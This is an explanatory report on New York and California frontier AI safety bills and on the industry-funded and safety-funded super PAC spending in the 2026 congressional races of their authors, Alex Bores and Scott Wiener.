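# Frontier AI bill authors running for Congress in 2026, and the AI super PAC money for and against them

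## The bills, the candidates and the rules on outside money

Two Democratic state legislators who had written bills on the safety of advanced AI ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, narrowly lost the June primary for an open seat in Manhattan. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, won an open seat in San Francisco in November. Political groups and donors had already been arguing over whether writing such a bill helps or hurts a Democrat seeking higher office, and one result supports each side.

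Frontier AI bills put safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A bill's author is the legislator who introduces it and leads it through a chamber. Other legislators can co-sponsor it, which takes far less work and attracts far less attention.

### What the bills required

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the California legislature in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough measure of how powerful a model is. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers, before training a model, to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Its strictest requirement barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass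 casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and the state attorney general could sue for penalties scaled to the cost of the computing power used in training.

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that size is a poor guide to danger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill imposed strict standards on large systems doing even basic tasks. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he left room for a California-only law if it was based on evidence.

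Newsom then convened an expert working group, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to turn its recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The law relies on disclosure, with no shutdown requirement and no bar on releasing a risky model. The text in the legislative archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish a report with each new model and tell a state office about critical safety incidents. Employees who work on catastrophic risks get whistleblower protection.

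The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed the cuts made during negotiations. The bill no longer required independent audits, which would have started in 2030. The maximum fine had dropped from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors had lost whistleblower protection. These cuts answered opponents' concerns, but two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would have to obey the law, supported it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

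New York's bill was the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) names its authors as Andrew Gounardes in the Senate and Bores in the Assembly. The version that passed in June 2025 was closer in spirit to SB 1047 than to SB 53. *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention.

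Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. But she had negotiated changes as a condition of signing, and they left little of the June text in place. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, an amendment Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original provisions with new ones, many of them copied word for word from SB 53. The amendment removed the ban on deploying risky models and stopped using spending on computing power to determine which developers count as large. The new test is the same $500 million revenue threshold that California uses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A start-up that had spent heavily on training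 but earned little would therefore escape the amended law's heavier duties, although the first version would have covered it.

New York kept some requirements that California lacks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must file ownership details with a new state office and pay its running costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, gives January 1, 2027 as the law's effective date. Bores's law had therefore been enacted but was not yet in effect when Manhattan Democrats voted in June 2026.

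| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with more than $100 million in total training cost | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Bar on releasing a risky model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
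| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Fate | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, then replaced | Signed March 2026 |

Both men could therefore say they had written a law regulating the largest AI companies, but both had to defend a law weaker than the bill they started with. In April 2026, New India Abroad reported, Saikat Chakrabarti, one of Wiener's opponents, accused him of watering down SB 53 after meeting AI lobbyists and of receiving super PAC support as the reward. Chakrabarti's figures are correct, and the committee analysis records the same cut in fines and the same weakening of whistleblower protections.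 These changes don't establish the alleged bargain, because sponsors often trim bills to get them past a governor, and this governor had vetoed Wiener's previous AI bill.

### The candidates and the seats

Before entering politics, Bores worked for five years as a data scientist at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, according to the neighbourhood news site West Side Rag. Bores says he resigned in 2019 over Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and Bloomberg Government (2026) called that account a key part of his campaign's message. In 2022 he won an Assembly seat representing part of the Upper East Side. He has described himself as the first Democrat with a computer science degree elected to any office in New York State.

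Bores ran in New York's 12th Congressional District, which has included both the Upper East Side and the Upper West Side since the 2022 redistricting. Its representative, Jerrold Nadler, first elected to Congress in 1992, was retiring. According to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*, Nadler endorsed Micah Lasher, a former aide, in February 2026. Lasher entered the Assembly two years after Bores and co-sponsored the RAISE Act. The field also included two men who were already well known: George Conway, a lawyer who co-founded the anti-Trump Lincoln Project, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy.

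Wiener had a much longer record than Bores, and AI was a small part of it. He spent five years on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors before entering the state Senate in 2016, and Ballotpedia's *Scott Wiener* lists him as chair of the Senate's housing committee in three successive two-year sessions. He was best known for his work on housing, which had also made him some enemies. In his first public interview as a congressional candidate, in November 2025, he discussed his housing and healthcare bills, Israel, immigration and the federal shutdown. The account by Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, does not mention AI. This was only one interview, and the reporter may have left AI out, but a similar article about Bores would be very unlikely to omit it.

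Wiener was running for California's 11th District, which covers nearly all of San Francisco and which Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had held since 1987. His main rivals were Connie Chan, a member of the Board of Supervisors, and Chakrabarti, a former software engineer who had been chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Ballotpedia's *Scott Wiener (D) and Connie Chan (D) advanced from the top-two primary* reports that Pelosi endorsed Chan in May 2026, while the state Democratic Party endorsed Wiener. Each bill author therefore ran against a candidate endorsed by the district's departing incumbent.

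Wiener had already been on the ballot for a larger share of his House district's voters than Bores had. California has fewer state Senate districts than congressional districts, and Wiener's Senate district included all of San Francisco. He had won three Senate elections there, the first by about two percentage points. New York has 150 Assembly districts and 26 congressional districts, so an Assembly member running for the House is a new name on the ballot to roughly five voters in six. Bores and Lasher both had this disadvantage.

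### Two kinds of primary

New York's primaries are closed, so only registered Democrats can vote in the Democratic primary. Eight candidates ran in the one on June 23, 2026, and a plurality was enough to win. Nadler had beaten his Republican opponent 80% to 19% in 2024, so the primary effectively decided who would go to Congress. Anyone trying to elect or defeat Bores had to persuade the district's registered Democrats by that date.

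California puts every candidate on one primary ballot, open to all voters, and the top two advance to November whatever their party. Eleven people ran in the 11th District on June 2. Wiener and Chan, both Democrats, took the two places and faced each other in the general election. Wiener needed only a top-two finish in June, and then a majority of an electorate that included Republicans and independents with no candidate of their own. California's rules favor a candidate whom voters outside the party can tolerate, while a reputation among committed Democrats helps more under New York's. That difference alone could make the same bill more useful to a candidate in one state than in the other.

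### Who can spend, and whose name appears

Federal law limits what anyone can give directly to a candidate. For the 2026 elections, an individual could give a House candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and corporations could give nothing. The large sums in both races therefore went through groups outside the campaigns.

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, including corporate money, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its advertising with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). An independent expenditure is money spent, without coordination with any campaign, to urge voters to elect or defeat a candidate. Groups also report these expenditures to the FEC, naming the candidate and stating whether the money supports or opposes them.

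A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that can do some election work as long as that is not its primary activity. It can pay for independent expenditures itself or give to a super PAC, and it generally does not have to name its donors publicly. This is the main way donors stay anonymous. If a company gives $5 million to a 501(c)(4) and the nonprofit passes the money to a super PAC, the super PAC can legally list the nonprofit as the donor, and the public record does not show that the money came from the company.

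Both sides of the AI fight had such a nonprofit. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposed Bores, had Build American AI, and the network that supported him had Public First Action at its centre. A group's name can mislead viewers even when the group discloses its donors. The advertisements against Bores came from Think Big, Leading the Future's affiliate for Democratic races, and a viewer would have had to look up its filings to learn who had funded it. Donations that arrive in the last weeks before a primary may also become public only after the vote. FEC records are therefore more reliable evidence of how much a group spent for or against a candidate than of whose money it was.

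### What would count as a credential

Having written a frontier AI bill is a credential if it makes a candidate more likely to win than a similar candidate who only supports the same policy, and a liability if it makes them less likely to win. The comparison is with a supporter because most Democrats in safe seats can vote for AI regulation without much risk. Donors and ambitious legislators want to know whether writing the bill makes a difference.

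A win or loss alone therefore doesn't show whether writing a bill helped a candidate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bores would have had a 20% chance of winning if he had only voted for the RAISE Act, and that writing it raised his chance to 40%. Writing the bill would have helped him a lot, but he would still have been more likely to lose than to win. Similarly, Wiener could have won even if writing his bill hurt him, provided his other advantages were large enough. The closest comparison is Lasher, who supported the same policy as Bores but didn't write the bill. However, Lasher also had Nadler's endorsement and longer experience in New York government, so the gap between him and Bores can't be attributed to the bill.

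Writing an AI bill can affect a candidate's campaign through votes, donations, endorsements and the opposition it draws. The effect on votes depends on how much AI matters to people when they choose a candidate. A large majority can favour AI rules and still vote based on rents or on who will stand up to Trump. Donations don't require such broad support, because a few hundred people who care intensely about AI safety can finance a campaign. They also have more reason to back a law's author than a co-sponsor. The effect on endorsements falls somewhere in between, since an advocacy group may want to reward a candidate who championed its cause, while party figures tend to back people they have worked with.

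Bores's race was unusual because Leading the Future had publicly pledged to defeat him over the RAISE Act. Attack ads can make a candidate lose, but they can also make a little-known Assembly member famous and bring in money from the other side. Rivals can then use that money against the candidate. Fortune (2026) reported that moments into a debate in early June, Lasher suggested Bores would be beholden to the big tech players supporting his campaign.

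## The industry's case for opposing the authors of state AI bills

Leading the Future went beyond lobbying against the RAISE Act. It promised to keep the bill's author out of Congress and warned politicians in other states that it would oppose them too. The group argues that Congress, not the states, should write the rules for AI, and its campaign against these politicians is meant to reduce the number of state bills. Someone could agree that Congress should write the rules and still think the tactic was a mistake.

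### One national framework

In a statement on November 17, 2025, the group's leaders, the political strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called the RAISE Act an example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. They wanted "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework for AI", which they said would create jobs and protect users. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report from the same day, quotes the statement at length.

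The industry argues that the strictest state's rule tends to become the rule everywhere, because a developer trains a frontier model once, sells it in every state, and can't easily run a different version in each. Voters elsewhere have no say in that rule. Two states can also make demands that are hard to meet together, and each new law brings its own definitions, deadlines and regulator. Congress could instead set one rule for the whole country. The industry also worries that Chinese developers will keep advancing while American companies deal with conflicting state laws. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised the issue of competition when the group launched. CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy* reports his warning that the United States could lose its lead in AI if it failed to adopt favourable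 policies.

In November 2025, the group could cite a good example of how state rules differed. New York's RAISE Act, as passed, barred the release of risky models and California's SB 53 did not, so a developer could have complied with SB 53 and still violated the RAISE Act.

Hochul's amendments dropped the ban and brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. The two states had removed most of the conflict between their laws without help from Congress, although a third state could still pass something quite different.

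The claim about China is harder to assess because, in the passages CNBC quoted, Moffatt and Vlasto did not estimate how long the RAISE Act would delay an American model. A ban on release might cause a long delay, but a requirement to publish a safety framework probably wouldn't, since several leading developers already published one voluntarily.

The news site NOTUS called "national framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws, and noted that attempts in Congress to limit those laws failed twice in 2025. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto denied that his group was against state laws and said it wanted a broad and consistent framework for the country. In the same article, Brad Carson, who leads the rival Public First network, accepted that a "comprehensive federal approach" could properly override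 state rules.

Both networks would accept preemption under some conditions, and much of their dispute is about timing. Carson's side wants Congress to pass a serious federal standard before it blocks state laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, write that Leading the Future had backed preemption without an equivalent federal standard. If they are right, that position could have led to fewer rules of any kind for some years, whatever the group hoped Congress would do later.

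### The network and its money

Leading the Future launched in late August 2025. Its press release, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), said the group would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as well as the people who support such policies. The group was therefore threatening individual politicians from the start, three months before it named one.

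The supporters listed in the release included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, where Bores used to work. OpenAI was not on the list, but Hashim and Irwin report that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, helped found the group.

Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Republicans. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. The network is also divided by party, with Think Big spending in Democratic primaries, American Mission spending in Republican ones, and Leading the Future serving as the umbrella group for both. The same donors can therefore pay for ads in Manhattan under one name and in conservative districts under another. But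 CNBC reported in November that the Trump White House, which largely shared the group's policy aims, was frustrated by its ties to Democratic operatives.

The fourth main body is Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) said its job was to advertise about issues, while the super PACs spent on elections. On November 24, 2025, the nonprofit began a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025). This campaign is easy to confuse with the effort against Bores because the two were announced a week apart and the $10 million figure was later attached to both.

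Both the donors, who wanted fewer state rules, and their opponents, who wanted more, had commercial reasons for their positions. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the researcher Molly White, a critic of the tech industry, who said the political fight mirrored the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. In Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), Adam Kovacevich, who founded the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, argues that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. His group opposed SB 53, so he is hardly neutral, but he is well placed to know how the industry saw the fight.

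At launch, the network said donors had committed more than $100 million, and it later said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. But its super PACs reported raising only $50.8 million by that date and still holding $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million.

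In April 2026 the network raised its claimed total to more than $140 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the main super PAC's new filing showed $25 million in first-quarter donations. The two filings total about $76 million, which matches the "more than $75 million" that Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* gave in late June, just after the New York primary. Hashim and Irwin found no new donations to Leading the Future in its third-quarter filing.

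The group's claimed total of $125 million for the end of 2025 was about $74 million more than federal filings showed at the time. There are several possible reasons. A donor can commit money and pay later, or never. Brockman pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff, according to Hashim and Irwin. Donations to Build American AI would not show up as the super PACs' receipts unless the nonprofit passed them on, and the launch plan also included state super PACs, which generally report to state authorities. It's unclear from public records how much of the gap each of these explains.

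Some of the money is also hard to trace. The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the filings up to late October. It found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A campaign finance watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, because the filings name the corporation rather than the firms that made or placed the advertisements. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

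### The November pledge

Politico seems to have been the first to report the campaign against Bores. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, published on November 17, cites what Moffatt and Vlasto told Politico about the plan. TechCrunch called the effort "multibillion-dollar", which must be a slip for "multimillion", since the network claimed little more than $100 million in all.

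Bores's account supports the smaller figure. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) recalls learning in a call on November 16 that the group had pledged "millions" against him. He writes that it did not specify a figure of at least $10 million until three weeks later. By Hashim and Irwin's count, the network eventually spent $8.2 million against him, less than it had threatened but still almost 30% of its total election spending by mid-October 2026.

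The group said it opposed Bores because of the RAISE Act. Moffatt and Vlasto accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI. According to Politico, the group also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who played political games with American leadership on AI.

Bores writes that the group's founders said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. That phrase does not appear in the parts of the statement that CNBC and Politico quoted, so it may be his own wording. But the announcement still reads as a warning, because it singled out Bores, named his bill as the reason and threatened others.

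The announcement came a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act and could have been meant for her as well. She faced re-election in 2026, and it showed her what the bill's supporters might have to deal with. There is no direct evidence that it influenced the changes she demanded.

### The Fairshake model

The tactic came from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and by Andreessen Horowitz, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections. Sledge describes its method as building a huge war chest, then spending it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and to support allies or potential allies in both parties. Fairshake and Leading the Future are linked by people as well as money. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico Magazine article, notes that Vlasto is also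 Fairshake's spokesperson. Moore (2025) pointed out the resemblance between the two groups within a day of Leading the Future's launch, in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*.

Fairshake's first target was Katie Porter, a Democratic representative running for an open Senate seat in California. It spent $10 million attacking her integrity, and when she lost the primary, the industry took the result as proof that the strategy worked, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto's political money cannon still has millions to deploy* (2024). Fairshake then spent $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York and $1.4 million against Representative Cori Bush of Missouri. Both had voted against a bill the industry wanted, and both lost their primaries. Cryptonewz's *Crypto Super PAC With $140M War Chest Threatens Sherrod Brown's 2026 Senate Bid* reports that Fairshake also spent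 more than $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a prominent critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee.

It isn't clear that the money decided any of these races. Fairshake took only partial credit for the defeats of Bowman and Bush. Brown was a Democrat running in a state that Donald Trump won comfortably on the same day. Porter polled well early but finished third with about 15% of the vote, and a loss that large is hard to attribute to one group's advertising.

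The advertisements against Porter did not mention cryptocurrency. Coinlive, retelling a 2024 New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, says they attacked her character and falsely implied that she had recently taken money from drug and oil companies. People close to Fairshake told Duhigg that its backers cared little about Porter herself and wanted to do more than damage her. This makes sense if the campaign was meant both to turn California's voters against her and to show politicians in Washington, who would read about who was paying for it, what could happen to a critic of crypto.

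Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens usually pegged to the dollar, and made progress on a broader crypto bill. CNBC presents both as results of Fairshake's spending. Trump had also courted the crypto industry before his victory, so the industry's fortunes would probably have improved without Fairshake. Still, the record was very attractive to AI investors deciding whether to copy the method, because several well-known politicians Fairshake opposed had lost and Congress had then acted in the industry's favor.

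### How one defeat could deter many legislators

Suppose a state legislator who hopes to run for Congress is deciding whether to write a frontier AI bill. In this invented example, she thinks donations and press attention from the bill would raise her chance of winning by 3 percentage points. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that the industry would target her for it, and that an attack would lower her chance of winning by 20 points. The risk of an attack lowers her chance by 2 points on average (10% of 20), so she still expects to gain 1 point by writing the bill.

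Then a legislator in another state writes a similar bill, draws an expensive attack and loses. The first legislator now puts her risk of being targeted at 20% and the damage at 25 points. Her expected loss has risen to 5 points, more than the 3 she hopes to gain, so she drops the idea even though nobody has threatened her or spent money in her district.

The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and no super PAC could run a $10 million campaign against more than a handful of them. But each legislator who hears about the first defeat can weigh the same risk, at no extra cost to the donors. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that this kind of spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He described Public First's support for Bores in the same terms, as a promise that it would stand by those who led on regulation.

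The signal works only if legislators know that the bill was the reason for the attack, so the group needed to say so publicly even if its advertisements were about something else. Legislators also have to believe that the group can afford to do it again. An announced $125 million is more convincing on that point than a disclosed $50.8 million, which gave the group good reason to publicise the larger number.

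The threat also falls mainly on authors. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future did not run a campaign against him. If co-sponsoring a bill is safe and leading it is dangerous, every legislator has a reason to wait for someone else to lead. A bill can't be introduced without an author, however many legislators are willing to co-sponsor it. The industry could therefore stop bills without changing anyone's opinion of AI regulation, even when polls show that the public wants it.

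One weakness of the Bores case as a warning is that it was unclear what he should have done differently. Kovacevich said the warning applied to those who lead a push for regulation without the industry's input. But Bores said he had consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting his bill, and TechCrunch reports that the talks led him to remove outside safety audits, which he said the industry would not accept. Legislators might conclude from this that compromising with AI companies offers no protection. Some would avoid the subject, while others might write the stronger bill because they expect to be attacked either way.

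The tactic can also backfire, because a candidate who wins despite the attacks shows others that they can too. Bores built his campaign's closing argument on this. A week before the primary, he wrote that his defeat would have a chilling effect on every statehouse and congressional office, while a victory would show other politicians they could run on AI and withstand the money spent against them. The people trying to beat him also expected the result to influence other politicians.

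### Does the group oppose all regulation?

Bores wrote that the donors wanted to stop any politician from trying to put guardrails on AI. Leading the Future denies this. When asked about Bores's loss, Vlasto said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

The network can cite some of the candidates it has supported as evidence that it does not oppose all AI rules. In May 2026 it endorsed three Democratic members of the House, Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), all three had said that AI needs regulation, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. By late October the network had spent about $1.1 million for Torres, $640,000 for Menendez and $290,000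 for Hoyle. It also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican in the House who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

These endorsements are weaker evidence than they look. Kovacevich observes that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win, and helping a likely winner earns goodwill whatever their views on AI. A member of Congress who wants federal rules also poses no threat to a group that mainly objects to state rules. The phrase "strong and smart guardrails" is also vague enough to describe almost any law.

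By July 2026 Vlasto was citing Leading the Future's support for the final version of the RAISE Act as evidence that the group did not oppose state laws. That version still puts binding duties on large developers, so it is wrong to say that the group opposes all regulation. It is fairer to say that it accepts disclosure rules of the kind California adopted and fights bills that go further, especially those that would let a state block a model's release.

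The network was still spending against Bores in June 2026, after Hochul had signed the amendments in March and the provisions it had most reason to fear were gone. CNBC says the group opposed him largely because he had pushed for the more aggressive version. It may have expected him to try again in Congress, where he could have worked on the framework it wanted. It had also told politicians across the country what would happen to people who wrote such bills, and dropping its campaign once Bores's bill was weakened would have made that threat much less convincing the next time.

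## The case that writing a safety bill is a credential, and the money behind it

Several of Bores's supporters thought Leading the Future's attack on him would win him votes, because Manhattan Democrats would dislike the people paying for it.

In an op-ed a week before the primary, Bores recalled Franklin Roosevelt telling a crowd in 1936 that he welcomed the hatred of his rich opponents. Bores wrote that Leading the Future's spending was "in its way, a credential", and that he welcomed it too. By his argument, writing a bill helps a candidate by provoking the industry, so an author whom the industry ignores doesn't get that benefit.

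### How an attack could help its target

The argument starts from public distrust of AI companies. A 2025 Gallup poll cited in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* found that 80% of Americans support AI safety even if it slows the technology down. In The American Prospect, Wimbish cites a Pew survey in which nearly 60% of respondents did not trust companies to develop AI safely.

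Few voters will read the RAISE Act, and any candidate can promise to stand up to the AI industry, but it is much harder to get the industry to spend millions against you. Voters who see that spending learn that AI investors, who have no reason to flatter the candidate, expect him to cause them trouble.

Publicity from the attack may have helped Bores too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that wants more regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin credited the backlash with lifting Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

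That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Leading the Future announced its campaign seven months before the vote, when an Assembly member would probably have polled badly against a Kennedy anyway. Candidates usually gain support as voters learn their names, and outside groups paid for more than $18 million of advertising in Bores's favour. If that advertising counts as part of the backlash, Calvin may be right that the attack helped Bores overall, but that wouldn't show that voters liked him better because the industry opposed him.

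Brad Carson wanted the Public First network's money to reassure other politicians. He told NOTUS that candidates should not have to fear "the Death Star" showing up whenever they discussed AI policy. He also said he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public opinion than $100 million and 15%.

After Bores lost, Carson told Politico that the result was "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money the AI safety movement could raise. He said he would welcome another fight like it. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress replied that Carson was spinning a failure.

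Kovacevich has a point. It is odd for Bores's largest backer to count his defeat as a victory when Bores had warned that it would frighten politicians across the country. Carson's narrower claim about fundraising is much better supported, since the filings show that his side outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin.

Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser whom OpenAI had just hired, also doubted the attack. He wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue Leading the Future should have supported Bores, because Lasher, unlike Bores, favoured a moratorium on new data centres.

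### Why a method built for crypto might fail on AI

Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that Fairshake's method worked because most voters pay no attention to cryptocurrency, so a member of Congress could drop a crypto bill to avoid Fairshake's advertisements without losing votes. But if constituents care about AI, a politician who gives in can lose votes, and a public fight with the industry reminds constituents which side the politician is on.

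Piper calls Leading the Future "a bet against AI's own importance", placed by many of the people building the technology. It is awkward for AI companies to predict that their products will transform the economy while relying on voters not to care who regulates them. Bores similarly told NOTUS that he expected AI to matter more to voters as it affected their jobs and electricity bills.

But the argument only works if voters connect the advertisement with AI. A character attack like Fairshake's on Katie Porter can hurt a candidate if voters don't know who paid for it, however strongly they feel about the industry.

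Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with union and progressive backing, spent its first $250,000 on two videos in which it said that "AI oligarchs" and a major Trump donor were trying to buy the seat. Adam Green, a board member of the group's linked nonprofit, told Wimbish that the aim was to turn the industry's volume of advertising "from an asset to a liability". His model was a Wisconsin Supreme Court race in which he believes Elon Musk's spending drove people to vote against Musk's side.

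Piper's article appeared the day before Bores lost, but his defeat alone doesn't refute its argument. The November results at first look more favorable to that argument. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

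However, these figures combine the two industries, and Piper's explanation requires crypto money to keep working while AI money fails. The candidates' party may explain more of the losses. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, including those the pro-safety groups supported.

### The groups that paid for Bores's defence

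Six groups handled most of the outside money for Bores. The table's figures come mainly from FEC records compiled in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and by Mission Local, and from You Can Push Back's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). The figures for the Public First network run to September 30, and the others end earlier.

| Group | Legal form | Known donors | Where the money went |
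|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Anthropic, $40 million, none of it for elections; other donors undisclosed | $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC; $1 million to Public First |
| Public First | Super PAC | Dario Amodei, $1 million; five other Anthropic employees, $2.15 million; Michael Cohen, $500,000; Public First Action, $1 million | $4.05 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC; no advertising of its own |
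| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Public First Action, $15.4 million; Public First, $4.05 million; a few individuals | $15.03 million for Bores |
| Dream NYC | Super PAC | Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic, $790,000; Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI, $200,000; Dylan Mavrides of Jane Street, $100,000 | $581,549 for Bores by early June |
| You Can Push Back | Super PAC | Chris Larsen, $3.51 million | $1.9 million in independent expenditures for Bores by the end of May |
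| Guardrails Alliance | Super PAC with a linked 501(c)(4) | Unions, progressive groups and tech workers, including $205,000 from two OpenAI employees | Nearly $300,000 for Bores |

Carson runs Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The network also includes Defending Our Values, a super PAC for Republican races. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported around the end of June that the group claimed to have raised $20 million of that total in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so if the claimed total is accurate, other donors had supplied about $60 million. The public can identify very few of them. Carson told CNBC that these other donors included employees of OpenAI, Google and X.

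About three-quarters of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money came from Public First Action, a nonprofit. The public record therefore traces the money behind most of the advertising that supported Bores to that nonprofit, but not to its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this arrangement in April 2026, when the nonprofit had passed on at least $5.5 million. By the end of September, the figure was at least $16.4 million.

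The criticism is fair, because Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue but declined to comment on its own donors. Leading the Future's main super PAC named the people who funded it, although The Intercept later found that the network had obscured where some of its spending went. Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, defended the use of the nonprofit as "pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but voters still couldn't see who was paying.

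Money given to the Public First super PAC is easier to follow. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that four Anthropic employees gave about $2.15 million between June 8 and June 11. Transformer's records show that Public First sent $2 million on June 12 to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was buying ads for Bores. The employees' names are public, but the Public First super PAC's second-quarter filing came out after the primary.

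The super PAC Dream NYC supported only Bores. According to Transformer, a government accountability group said the PAC's close ties to his campaign raised concerns about potentially illegal coordination.

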